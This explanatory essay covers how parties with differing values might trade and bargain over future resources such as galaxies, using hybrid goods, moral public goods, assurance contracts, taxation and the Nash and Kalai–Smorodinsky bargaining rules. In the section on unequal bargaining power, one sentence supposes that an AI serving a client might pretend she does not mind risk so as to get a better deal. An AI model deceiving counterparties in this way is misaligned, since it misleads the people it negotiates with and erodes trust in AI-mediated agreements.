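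| 8 | 0.21 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.0 times |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.3 times |

The gain peaks at about double, with four or five parties, and nearly disappears with twelve. A larger group would do better to split into subgroups of four or five, each with its own hybrid.

In practice *h* may fall faster than this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on any linear view, the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement of resources as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for epochs, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. As evidence that the best arrangement is far better than almost all the others, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

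To see how this affects hybrids, suppose there are a billion ways to use a galaxy, and each view gives at least half marks to only one in a thousand of them. If the views are unrelated, about a million uses will get at least half marks from a given view, about a thousand from two given views, and about one from three. Probably none will get them from four.

Most people like happiness, friendship and beauty, so a use of resources that pleases one person is more likely to please another than if their values were unrelated. This could make hybrids much easier to find. But Forethought suspects that people seem to agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. More reflection could lead their values to diverge, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

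People with similar views may even have less to trade than people with very different ones. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is very important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could put a shrine in a forest and leave the trees standing, so she and Claudia might both be happy with the same piece of land. But Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so for them *h* is close to 0.

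Two utilitarians could have the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best, or about what size of brain produces them with the fewest resources. Idris might get more from a deal with Petra than from one with a fellow hedonist who thinks Idris's minds feel nothing. But the problem won't always arise. If Annie and Bob both also care about feeding the hungry, they have something to offer each other.

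### Making the total bigger

Goldstein and Salib reject the conclusion that people with linear values would have nothing to trade. They say it assumes a fixed amount of resources and overlooks specialization and innovation, which can increase what everyone has even if they disagree about how to use it. In their example, one civilization specializes in propulsion research and another in turning matter into computers. Both gain from trading, because more of the universe moves out of reach with every year of delay. Even after every galaxy has an owner, innovation can get more out of each one.

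They add that civilizations with very different levels of technology can still trade because of comparative advantage, since even a party that is worse at everything can help by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose Idris's researchers need one year to design a better engine and one year to design a better computer, while Petra's need ten years for the engine and two for the computer. Working alone, Idris's team would finish both designs in two years and Petra's in twelve. If Idris's team designs the engine while Petra's starts on the computer, and the two teams then finish the computer together, both will have both designs after 16 months.

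This is a real gain, but a very small one on this scale. Each year of delay loses three or four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so finishing eight months early gains Idris two or three. Even a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 0.2 per cent of them.

Faster ships would make a much bigger difference. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how much fuel a probe carrying a 30-gram self-replicating machine would need to stop at another galaxy. They considered braking with nuclear fission from 50 per cent of the speed of light, with fusion from 80 per cent, and with antimatter from 99 per cent.

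The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the speed, as long as ships can maintain that speed. At 50 per cent of light speed, a civilization could reach an eighth of the 20 billion galaxies. At 80 per cent it could reach about half of them, and at 99 per cent about 97 per cent. So a party limited to fission, at 50 per cent of light speed, could reach almost eight times as many galaxies if a trading partner gave it antimatter technology, which allows 99 per cent. After that, better engines could add only another 3 per cent. Better computers might add much more, since they could increase what both Idris and Petra get from every galaxy.

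Trade of this kind can help people with linear values a lot, but only up to a limit. Idris's score depends on his share of the galaxies and on how well he uses them. Suppose he owns half of them and, working alone, would get only 40 per cent of what the best feasible technology could give him. He would then score 20. If sharing research with Petra brings both of them up to the best feasible technology, they each score 50, which is a bigger gain than even a perfect hybrid could give two equal parties. But neither can get past 50 in this way, because each galaxy must still hold either monuments or blissful minds.

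Technology may also stop being a reason to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that specialization could make a larger civilization more productive per unit of resources, but they assume this effect levels off at very large scales. If Idris and Petra each had billions of galaxies and superintelligent researchers, they might both soon reach the best possible technology without help. Goldstein and Salib accept that innovation might run out, but they cite an argument that it might not, because people may keep inventing things with a field's basic laws after discovering them. In computer science, for example, most of the useful inventions came after people had worked out what computation was.

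Some people would see a larger total as a loss. Wen wants galaxies left untouched, so a faster engine puts more of what she values at risk. She would rather pay Idris and Petra not to develop it.

Goldstein and Salib also expect markets to move resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Markets move resources this way when owners would rather have something else. Petra would sell a galaxy only for something that let her build more monuments than the galaxy would. If Idris had a better computer design, she might trade some of her galaxies for it. Once she had the best technology, he could offer her only other galaxies, so whoever owned most of the galaxies would keep most of them.

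### If the correct view is linear

If the correct moral view is linear, the score it gives the future depends heavily on how much its supporters own when they start to bargain. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in *N* people are altruists, they make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear wants of any kind. This means about one person in ten has linear wants, including all the altruists. The answer changes a lot if linear wants are more or less common. The table uses a figure of 1 altruist per 1,000 people.

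| People with linear wants | Altruists' share of that group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Everyone | 0.1% |

Few people today have ambitions for distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. That is a reason to expect a figure closer to the top row. But reflection and great wealth could both give many more people linear wants, including selfish ones, which would move the figure towards the bottom row. The altruists also disagree with one another, so those who hold the correct view would have less than the table suggests.

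If everyone starts with equal wealth and people like Marta sell their distant galaxies, the altruists will end up with a share of those galaxies roughly equal to their share of the linear group. Without a hybrid good, their score will be roughly the same share, which is 1 out of 100 in the middle row. For a mostly-great future without any hybrids, about half of the linear group would have to hold the correct view. That would be about 1 person in 20 if a tenth of people had linear wants, and half of all people if everyone did.

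A small group can gain proportionally much more from a hybrid than two equal parties can. Suppose the altruists own 1 per cent of the galaxies, people like Petra own the rest, and each side rates a hybrid at 98 per cent of its own ideal use. Petra's side loses 2 per cent of a galaxy's value for each galaxy it converts to the hybrid, so receiving the altruists' 1 per cent makes up for converting half of all the galaxies. The altruists' score rises from 1 to 49, and Petra's side keeps its original 99. In general, the altruists can multiply their score by up to *h*/(1 − *h*), where *h* is each side's rating of the hybrid as a fraction of its ideal. If both sides rate it at 80 per cent, the altruists can only quadruple their score.

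The altruists could also agree on a different hybrid with each owner, so they don't need one that suits everyone. The owners might have to give up very little. If Petra doesn't care whether the minds inside her monuments are happy, and making them happy reduces the monuments' grandeur by only 1 per cent, the altruists could trade for happy minds in every galaxy. But they might be far from the best possible minds. If the correct view is exacting and these minds have only a hundredth of the value of the ideal, the altruists would score 1, the same as they could have scored without a deal.

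Forethought concludes that a mostly-great future is plausible if the correct linear view is unusually easy to combine with other people's values, but thinks this condition is unlikely to hold. If nobody carries out threats that destroy value, linear views are the only ones on which Forethought expects trade and compromise to fall short of a mostly-great future. But Petra and the altruists might also share some faint wish that they could pool resources to fulfill.

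## Goods that many people value a little

Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each has a private project that means nothing to the others, such as building monuments to their family or making copies of themselves. Each would also be slightly pleased if distant galaxies held civilisations of happy people, but values a galaxy of these a thousandth as much as a galaxy used for the private project. Acting alone, none of them would use their galaxy for happy civilisations. If they all pursue their own projects, each gets one galaxy's worth of what they want most. If they all switch to happy civilisations, there are a million such galaxies, which each owner values as much as 1,000 galaxies used for their own project.

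Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor open their 2026 Forethought essay on the subject with this example. They use the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as poverty relief or the protection of wild places. If *N* people each value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their own project, they all gain by switching when *N* × *m* is more than 1. A single owner of all million galaxies would have no reason to switch, since the private project would be worth a million to them and the shared good only 1,000. More people who want a moral public good can join without changing it, whereas a hybrid good gets harder to design with each party that joins.

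The economist Milton Friedman made the same point about charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would be "benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". So people might all be willing to give, but only if assured that everyone else would too. Friedman thought neighbours in a small community could press one another to give, but that this was much harder in large, impersonal societies. He accepted the argument as a reason for governments to guarantee everyone a minimum income. The name "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano, who was arguing against Friedman's son David. Forethought calls it ironic that David had overlooked his father's point.

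An ordinary public good, such as a flood defence, protects people who paid nothing towards it. Owners of some public goods can still charge for part of the benefit, as when ships paid harbour fees that may have funded lighthouses. But nobody can charge Petra for being glad that a distant civilisation exists. A donor may also enjoy a warm glow from helping, but Forethought counts that as a private good because only donors get it. Moral public goods could matter more in future, because someone who decides what happens to a galaxy they will never visit gains little from it beyond satisfying their moral or ideological wishes.

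### How a society would spend $100 trillion

To include ordinary comforts, Forethought adds the shared good to its model of someone who spends money on basics and on copies of themselves. It imagines 10 billion such people with $100 trillion between them. Each person's satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is the person's spending on basics, *y* is their spending on copies, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. A dollar spent on copies adds 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

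Without coordination, the shared good doesn't change what people buy. One person who controls all the money still spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

Now suppose they can agree that when one of them puts a dollar into the shared good, all of them do. Each dollar a person gives up then buys $10 billion of the shared good, which adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05. That is twice what a dollar of copies adds, so nobody buys copies. People also spend less on basics. The next dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.05 when *x* reaches 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

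| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's satisfaction roughly doubles, from 260 to 505. This is far less than the galaxy owners' thousandfold gain because 10 billion people are only twice the 5 billion needed to make the shared good worth buying. With 4 billion people, a coordinated dollar would add only 0.02 to each person's satisfaction, and they would all keep buying copies.

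The case for spreading power widely depends on how much more people care about their private projects than about these shared goods. Forethought finds it quite plausible that they will care a few thousand or a few million times as much, and somewhat plausible that they will care a few billion times as much. Power might therefore need to be spread among thousands, millions or billions of people.

Above the threshold, how much people care about the shared good hardly affects how much they spend on it. If everyone in the model valued it ten times as much, each would cut spending on basics from $100 to $1, and spending on the shared good would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion. Forethought had worried that people might agree about what is good and still spend most of their money on themselves. The model suggests that even a weak preference for the shared good is enough to prevent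 this if people can coordinate, and that what people value matters more than how strongly they value it.

### Agreements that people can refuse

Suppose all 10 billion have agreed, and one of them secretly goes back to spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. The others still fund almost $99 trillion of the shared good. Her satisfaction rises from 505 to about 755, and the loss of her contribution lowers it by only about a twenty-millionth of a point. Everyone else has the same temptation, and if they all give in, everyone's satisfaction falls back to 260. This is free-riding, which means leaving others to pay for a good that the free-rider also values.

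People can free-ride on a public good by pretending to want it less than they do. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), the economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that each person benefits from doing this, and concluded that no decentralised system of prices could determine how much of the good to provide.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok, in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), distinguished free-riding from the fear of wasting effort if others don't contribute. His example is a town that needs a dike to hold back a river. A townsperson who helps when the others do gets a payoff of 900, while one who stays home as the others build it gets 950. A person who works on the dike alone loses 100, because an unfinished dike holds back nothing. So even someone who would never free-ride might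 stay home.

An assurance contract deals with that fear, because people who sign it contribute only if enough others sign too. But people would still be tempted to refuse and take 950 instead of 900. The mayor could remove this temptation by building the dike only if everyone in town agrees to help, since anyone who refused would then end up with nothing. But then the town would flood if even one stubborn or confused person refused. The organiser of such a contract among 10 billion people would also have to judge correctly what every one of them wants.

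A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but brings back free-riding. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value the shared good at 1 per cent of their own project. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and the $900 that goes to the shared good is worth $9 to each of the 1,000 people. Signatories therefore come out $8 ahead, and non-signatories $9 ahead. If fewer than 900 sign, nobody pays. For simplicity, the model treats any payments beyond the first 900 as wasted.

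A person's signature makes a difference only if at least 899 others sign. If exactly 899 do, it secures the deal and the signer gains $8. If more do, the deal would have passed anyway, and signing costs $1. Suppose everyone signs with the same probability. If that probability were 95 per cent, the deal would almost certainly pass without any given person, so everyone would rather not sign. People are indifferent between signing and not signing only when 8 times the chance of exactly 899 other signatures equals the chance of 900 or more. This happens when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent. On average, 895 people then sign, just short of the target, and the deal passes about a third of the time.

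The next table applies the same equation, with a 90 per cent threshold, to larger groups.

| People | Value of the shared good, compared with own project | Net gain to each signatory if the deal passes | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $8 | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $899 | 81% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $899 | 0.11% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $89,999 | 99% |

Forethought prints the chance in the third row as 0.001 per cent, but its equation gives about 0.11 per cent, or roughly 1 in 900. Either way the deal almost never passes, though everyone would gain $899 for each dollar they put in. The million galaxy owners would usually succeed with the same gain at stake, because each signature is more likely to decide the outcome in a smaller group. If the deal among 100 million people had an even chance of passing, one signature would decide the outcome about once in 7,500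 times. Signing would then bring an expected gain of 12 cents and an expected cost of 50 cents, so fewer people would sign, until the deal had almost no chance of passing.

The model assumes that everyone signs with the same probability. The deal would also be stable if exactly 900 of the 1,000 people signed and the rest refused, since each signature would then be decisive. An organiser could try to arrange this by publishing a list of the 900, but everyone would want to be left off it.

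Tabarrok proposed solving the assurance problem with a dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the deal fails. Suppose the contract needs every signature. People who expect the others to sign should sign too, because the good is worth more to them than its price, and people who expect the deal to fail should sign to collect the bonus. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. With a lower threshold, just enough people sign and the rest free-ride. The result is also weaker when people don't know how much others value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to provide. The organiser makes the most profit by requiring half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds half the time.

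The idea has done well in the laboratory. *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers* lists a 2019 experiment by Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which bonuses for early contributors nearly doubled the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns. The bonuses paid for themselves, even counting the cost of failed campaigns.

Forethought doubts that bonuses would solve the problem at scale. A contract that requires everyone's agreement still fails if one person refuses. With a lower threshold, the bonus has to be small compared with what people expect to pay, because otherwise the organiser could spend the bonus money on the good itself. The bonus also pays out only if the good isn't funded, so it does little to deter people who free-ride in the hope that others will fund it. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to supply the matching money.

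*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) also proves a limit on what any voluntary scheme can do. Economists had designed rules that would provide the right amount of a public good, but these rules assumed that everyone had to take part. Saijo and Yamato let people choose whether to join. In one of their examples, Ruth has $3 and Sam has $4. Ruth's satisfaction is the money she keeps plus 2 times the natural logarithm of the amount of the good, and Sam's is the same with a 3 in place of the 2. The best plan charges Ruth $2 and Sam $3 for five units of the good, but each would rather stay out while the other joins. Ruth scores about 4.2 if both join and 5.2 if she keeps her $3 and Sam buys three units on his own. Sam scores 5.8 if both join and 6.1 if he leaves Ruth to pay.

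Saijo and Yamato prove that no scheme meeting some mild conditions can make everyone want to join in every economy of a broad class. For the schemes they examine most closely, the cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually vanish. The proof assumes that people know one another's preferences. It would not apply to an organiser who could cancel the good unless everyone joined, which would require the power to stop people from providing the good themselves. It also concerns goods that people can buy in any amount, and Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that voluntary participation can work well when a good is all or nothing, like the dike. Experiments have also had better results than the theory predicts, with cooperation emerging through spite among the participants.

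Forethought at first expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary contracts work, because it could help people reach agreements more easily and make credible promises. It could also predict who would accept a deal, so a contract that needed every signature might no longer be fragile. But predicting who would accept also gives people a new way to free-ride. If Petra expects an organiser to offer such a contract, she can have her mind altered so that she no longer cares about happy civilisations. The organiser predicts that she would refuse and leaves her out, and the others fund the good she used to want. By her original values, she comes out ahead. But if everyone does the same, nobody is left to make the deal.

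If the organiser could check the history of people's values, they could announce in advance that the deal must include everyone who ever cared about the good. Petra would then lose by changing her values, because the deal would fail if she refused to join. But she could try to change them before the announcement, and each side would have a reason to commit first. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution.

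### Taxes and the spread of power

Social pressure can get people to contribute without a contract, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond communities of hundreds or thousands, which is roughly Friedman's point about small communities. Norms are also hard to renegotiate if they demand too much or reward the wrong cause. The remaining option is taxes. Forethought concludes that shared goods are most likely to get funding if many people hold power and a government can tax them for the goods they vote for. It is wary of futures in which individuals have complete control over their own resources, or in which millions of independent states have no way to make one another contribute.

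Elected leaders may have their own reasons to fund shared goods. Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' spending by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a leader can either give $1 billion to supporters or spend it on a road network worth $100 to each citizen. A king who depends on a thousand nobles can give each of them $1 million, which they would prefer to the roads. A president who depends on 50 million voters could give each only $20, so building the roads wins more support.

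The same logic applies to goods that people value for moral reasons, if the leader needs enough supporters. When each supporter values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as a thousandth of a dollar for themselves, the leader does better by funding it if more than a thousand supporters are needed. In the model with 10 billion people, funding the good is better only if the leader needs more than 5 billion supporters, which is also a bare majority.

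Friedman worried that a majority might tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no safeguard except the voters' self-restraint. The worry is serious in the $100 trillion economy. If half the people took all the money and spent it on themselves, each of them would have $20,000 and a satisfaction of 510, slightly more than the 505 from funding the shared good together. The galaxy owners would be much less tempted, because a majority that seized every galaxy could at most double what it had, while the shared good multiplies it by a thousand.

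Taxes also make people pay for goods they don't care about, and a minority may never get funding for the things it values. Forethought would prefer a system that let any group pool its money without forcing others to join. It supports taxation because it hasn't found such a system that works.

Whether this spending would be good depends on which values people share. They might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which would be worse than spending nothing. Or they might set aside large regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought considers worthless. In either case, it might be better if everyone kept buying copies of themselves, provided those copies had lives worth living. Forethought doubts that such cases will dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

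The good that receives the most money may not be the one that the most people value. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on copies, and a dollar spent on humanity's shared good at 0.01 per cent. Of the world's 10 billion people, 1 billion belong to the nation and feel the same way. If they all agree to give a dollar to the nation, the nationalist values the total as much as 10 million dollars spent on copies. An agreement among all 10 billion people to give a dollar to the shared good would be worth only 1 million, so the nationalist backs the nation.

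A good that all humans want may still be far from the best use of resources. For example, people might favour minds like their own when other kinds of mind could have more joy or freedom for the same resources. Forethought's main reason for hope is that, if there is a correct moral view, many people may care at least a little about what it recommends. But the deal would fund those recommendations only if the strength of that concern, multiplied by the number of people who share it, outweighed all their other shared wishes.

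### When one ruler would fund more

The case for spreading power relies on the assumption that people's wants are linear. Suppose instead that a person gets √*x* from spending *x* on private goods and 0.1 × √*g* from total spending *g* on the shared good, so that both wants weaken as people satisfy them. With 100 people, the share of resources spent on the shared good depends on the arrangement as follows.

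| Who decides | Share spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| 100 people acting separately | 0.01% |
| One ruler | 1% |
| 100 people who coordinate | 50% |

A ruler spends a hundred times as much on the shared good as 100 people who can't coordinate. One person's private wants are easier to fill than a hundred people's, so the ruler sooner reaches the point where they would rather spend another dollar on the shared good than on themselves. If the 100 people can coordinate, they do better than either. Without coordination, spreading power more widely reduces spending on the shared good.

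A ruler who controls all the resources sometimes gives more to a shared good than people who coordinate would. Suppose there are 200 units of resources and 100 people. Each person needs one unit, has no private use for more, and values each unit of the shared good at 0.005. A ruler keeps one unit and gives 199 to the shared good. If the people instead hold two units each, they meet their own needs first. When everyone gives one unit, each person gains only 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, which is less than the unit is worth to them for their own needs. They therefore spend 100 units on themselves and 100 on the shared good.

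Most people are worse off under the ruler, even though more is spent on the shared good. When the people hold the resources, each scores 1.5. Under the ruler, the other 99 get nothing for themselves and score just under 1, while the ruler scores almost 2.

Some people give a fixed share of their budget to shared goods. If everyone gives a tenth, a tenth of all resources goes to shared goods, whether society has one ruler, many uncoordinated people or perfect coordination. Coordination lowers the price of shared goods but doesn't change how much these people spend on them. Forethought's essay adds that such a person cares about how much they themselves give, so their giving behaves more like a private good than a public one. Among the kinds of preference the essay covers, coordination never reduces shared spending, while spreading power sometimes does.

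### Cooperating with people out of reach

An argument called evidential cooperation in large worlds could lead even a sole ruler to fund shared goods. Its supporters assume that the universe, or a multiverse, contains vast numbers of decision-makers whom we can never reach, and that some of them reason much as we do. Our choices are then evidence about theirs, which evidential decision theory treats as a reason to act.

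If a ruler spends a dollar on copies of herself, she learns that similar agents elsewhere are probably buying copies of themselves, which she doesn't value unless those agents are exactly like her. If she spends the dollar on the shared good, she learns that they are probably buying it too, and she values it wherever it exists. If a trillion such agents share her moral wishes and only a thousand share her private ones, the shared good has a billionfold advantage. Free-riding is no longer worthwhile, because her decision to free-ride is evidence that the others will too. Forethought thinks that even a 1 per cent correlation between the agents' decisions could be enough, given how many agents there might be.

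Many people will reject the last premise. According to causal decision theory, we should judge an act by its effects, and the ruler's dollar has no effect on distant agents. Even someone who accepts the premise has to guess how closely their own choices match those of distant agents. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about how large the advantage would be, because they disagree about how often agents who reason alike also have the same private wishes.

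## How starting shares, timing and decision rules shape a bargain

Two parties who would both gain from a deal usually have many such deals to choose from. Suppose Idris and Petra are about to fight over 100 galaxies, and the fight would leave Petra with 50, Idris with 20 and the other 30 in ruins. Petra would accept any peaceful split that gives her more than 50, and Idris would accept any that gives her less than 80. Every split in between is a Pareto improvement over fighting. Which one they reach depends on the rule they use to choose, what each could get without a deal, when they bargain and who gets a say.

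### Two rules for sharing the gains

The rule that Tomasik applied to ecologists and animal welfarists comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Call the parties' fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂, and what a deal gives them *x* and *y*. The parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains:

(*x* − *d*₁) × (*y* − *d*₂)

The product is largest when Petra and Idris each get their fallback plus half of the 30 galaxies they save, which gives Petra 65 and Idris 35.

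In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, and the product would fall to 56, because this would cut Jack's gain by a fifth and raise Bill's by only a sixth.

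Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) states them in their modern form. The parties never settle on a deal if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. Changing the units one party uses to measure its satisfaction doesn't change the deal, which is important here because the principals' scales share no unit. And if deals they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, the parties still make the same choice.

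To prove this, we can choose each party's units so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). Then no available deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to a gamble with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1), and the product of their expected gains would exceed the maximum of 1. If the parties could choose from a larger, symmetrical set that includes all the real deals and in which each deal's gains add up to at most 2, they would choose (1, 1), because it is the only deal in that set that gives equal gains and wastes nothing. Since (1, 1) is also a real deal, removing the imaginary ones shouldn't change their choice.

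Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, rejected the condition about unavailable deals. Their rule uses the most that each party could get from any deal the other would accept, written *a*₁ and *a*₂. The parties choose the best deal that gives both of them the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(*x* − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*y* − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂)

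They replaced the condition they dropped with a requirement that a party never lose when more deals become possible, as long as the most the other party could get stays the same. Nash's rule doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the best deals for Petra and Idris run in a straight line from scores of 0 and 100 to 75 and 75, then in another to 100 and 0. Under both rules, each scores 75. A new technology then moves the best deals to a single line from 0 and 100 to 100 and 70. Whatever Petra scores, Idris could now do at least as well as before. But under Nash's rule, Petra would get 100 and Idris would drop to 70, so he would have a reason to block the technology. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both would rise to about 77.

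The two rules can also disagree about a simple division. Suppose a fight would now destroy everything, so both fallbacks are zero. All the galaxies suit Petra's monuments, but only half suit Idris's blissful minds. If *x* is Petra's share of the galaxies and *y* is the share that Idris can use, then *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *y* ≤ 0.5.

| Rule | Petra's share | Idris's share | Petra's score out of 100 | Idris's score out of 100 |
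|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 1/3 | 67 | 67 |

Under Nash's rule, the limit on what Idris can use makes no difference, because they would have split the galaxies evenly without it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the limit lowers the most he could hope for, so his share falls.

A third rule, which economists call egalitarian, gives both parties the same gain. Under this rule, neither party ever loses when more deals become possible, but the parties need a common unit to compare their gains. Idris and Petra each get half if they measure their gains in galaxies, but Petra gets two thirds if they use their own scales from 0 to 100. Neither measure is more correct than the other, so principals whose scales share no unit can't use this rule.

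### What the parties start with

Under Nash's rule, a party with a better fallback gets a better deal. If Idris built defences that let him keep 30 galaxies instead of 20 after the original fight, leaving 20 ruined, he would get 40 in the settlement instead of 35. He would also get 40 without new defences if he found a way to make the fight ruin ten more of Petra's galaxies.

Kıbrıs describes a version of the rule for parties with unequal bargaining power. It gives each party's gain an exponent that reflects the party's strength, and the exponents add up to 1. If Petra's exponent is 0.9 and Idris's is 0.1, she takes 27 of the 30 galaxies that peace saves.

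The number of parties matters too. Idris and Petra would split 100 galaxies evenly if both had a fallback of zero. But if Petra's two sisters joined the talks as separate parties, each wanting monuments of her own, the rule would give each of the four 25 galaxies, half of what Idris would have had before. People therefore have to settle who counts as a party, and how much weight each one has, before they use the rule.

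Nash assumed that the bargainers had equal skill and knew each other's preferences. If they don't, a party may gain by hiding how much it wants to settle. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff of 0 to 100 per cent on the country's imports of European goods. If neither side minds risk, they agree on 50 per cent under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the country's satisfaction grows with the square root of the tariff, it prefers a safe deal to a gamble, and the tariff falls to 33 per cent under Nash's rule and 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

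This is bad for people like Marta, who would rather settle than gamble. Under Nash's rule, people do best by acting as if they don't mind risk, whatever the other side does. An AI that faithfully served Marta might therefore pretend she didn't mind risk, unless the other side could check what she really wanted.

Parties can also disagree about which rule to use. In the example where only half the galaxies suit Idris, Petra might insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and ask for two thirds, while Idris insists on Nash's rule and asks for half. Together they ask for seven sixths of the galaxies, so if each has already committed its AI to its own rule, both may end up with the fallback.

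In 1986 Van Damme proposed a way to resolve such a conflict. Each party names a rule, and if their demands don't fit together, they remove every deal that gives a party more than it asked for. They then apply both rules to the remaining deals, and repeat. Idris keeps asking for half, while Petra's demand falls from 2/3 to 4/7, 8/15 and 16/31, approaching a half. Van Damme showed that for a large class of rules, the only stable outcome of this game is for both parties to name Nash's rule. But Petra would do better under her own rule, so she has no reason to accept his procedure unless she agreed to it before knowing whom it would favour.

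### Bargaining early or late

Suppose Idris and a woman called Nadia are dividing 100 galaxies. Idris values every galaxy equally. Nadia wants a comfortable life, which is worth 1 to her, and after that each galaxy is worth 0.001. Providing the comfort uses up no galaxies. If they bargain while she is still poor, and she will go without the comfort if they fail, Nash's rule maximises

(100 − *g*) × (1 + 0.001*g*)

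where *g* is the number of galaxies she takes. The first galaxy would raise her gain by a tenth of a per cent and lower his by 1 per cent, so she takes none. If they bargain after she has become rich, the comfort is already part of her fallback. The product becomes (100 − *g*) × 0.001*g*, and she takes 50.

| When they bargain | Rule | Nadia's galaxies | Idris's score out of 100 | Nadia's score out of 100 |
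|---|---|---|---|---|
| While she is poor | Nash | 0 | 100 | 91 |
| While she is poor | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| After she is rich | Either | 50 | 50 | 95 |

If they wait, Nadia gains four or five points and Idris loses 50 under Nash's rule. Forethought similarly argues that, in Nash bargaining, people like Nadia would be much easier to satisfy today than once they are very rich and have only their linear wants left.

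This depends on how much there is to divide. Nadia takes no galaxies in the early bargain only because all 100 together are worth less to her than the comfort. If there were 10,000, she would take 4,500 even while poor. If there were 20 billion to divide, which is all the reachable galaxies, she would leave them all to Idris only if a comfortable life were worth at least 20 billion times as much to her as one galaxy.

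The advantage of bargaining early also shrinks if Nadia expects to become rich anyway. If she has a 95 per cent chance of getting the comfort without a deal, her fallback is 0.95, and she would take 25 galaxies. She would take none only if that chance were 90 per cent or less. An early bargain is therefore more useful to Idris while people are unsure whether they will do well out of advanced AI.

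Another reason to settle some things early, Forethought points out, is that nobody yet knows what they would value after careful reflection. People might now accept a widely endorsed way of reflecting that they would reject once they knew where it led. Similarly, someone who didn't know whether they would turn out like Idris or like Nadia might prefer the early deal. If they thought both equally likely and counted points on the two scales equally, they would expect about 95 points from bargaining early under Nash's rule and 73 from bargaining late.

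But an early deal might lock in a mistake. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, especially those on AI rights and the use of space. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later.

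Expiry dates would undo some of the benefit of bargaining early. If Nadia's deal came up for renewal after she had become rich, she could ask for 50 galaxies. MacAskill also warns that people might spend huge amounts competing for influence at each renewal. To limit the damage, the deal could make the division of galaxies permanent but let the rules on their use expire.

### Who gets a say

Trade can help the correct moral view only if someone who holds it has something to trade. Forethought therefore regards concentration of power as a major obstacle. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct view, and those with power are a random sample of everyone. If ten people hold all the power, the chance that at least one of them has the correct view is about 1 per cent. The chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and almost 100 per cent with 10,000.

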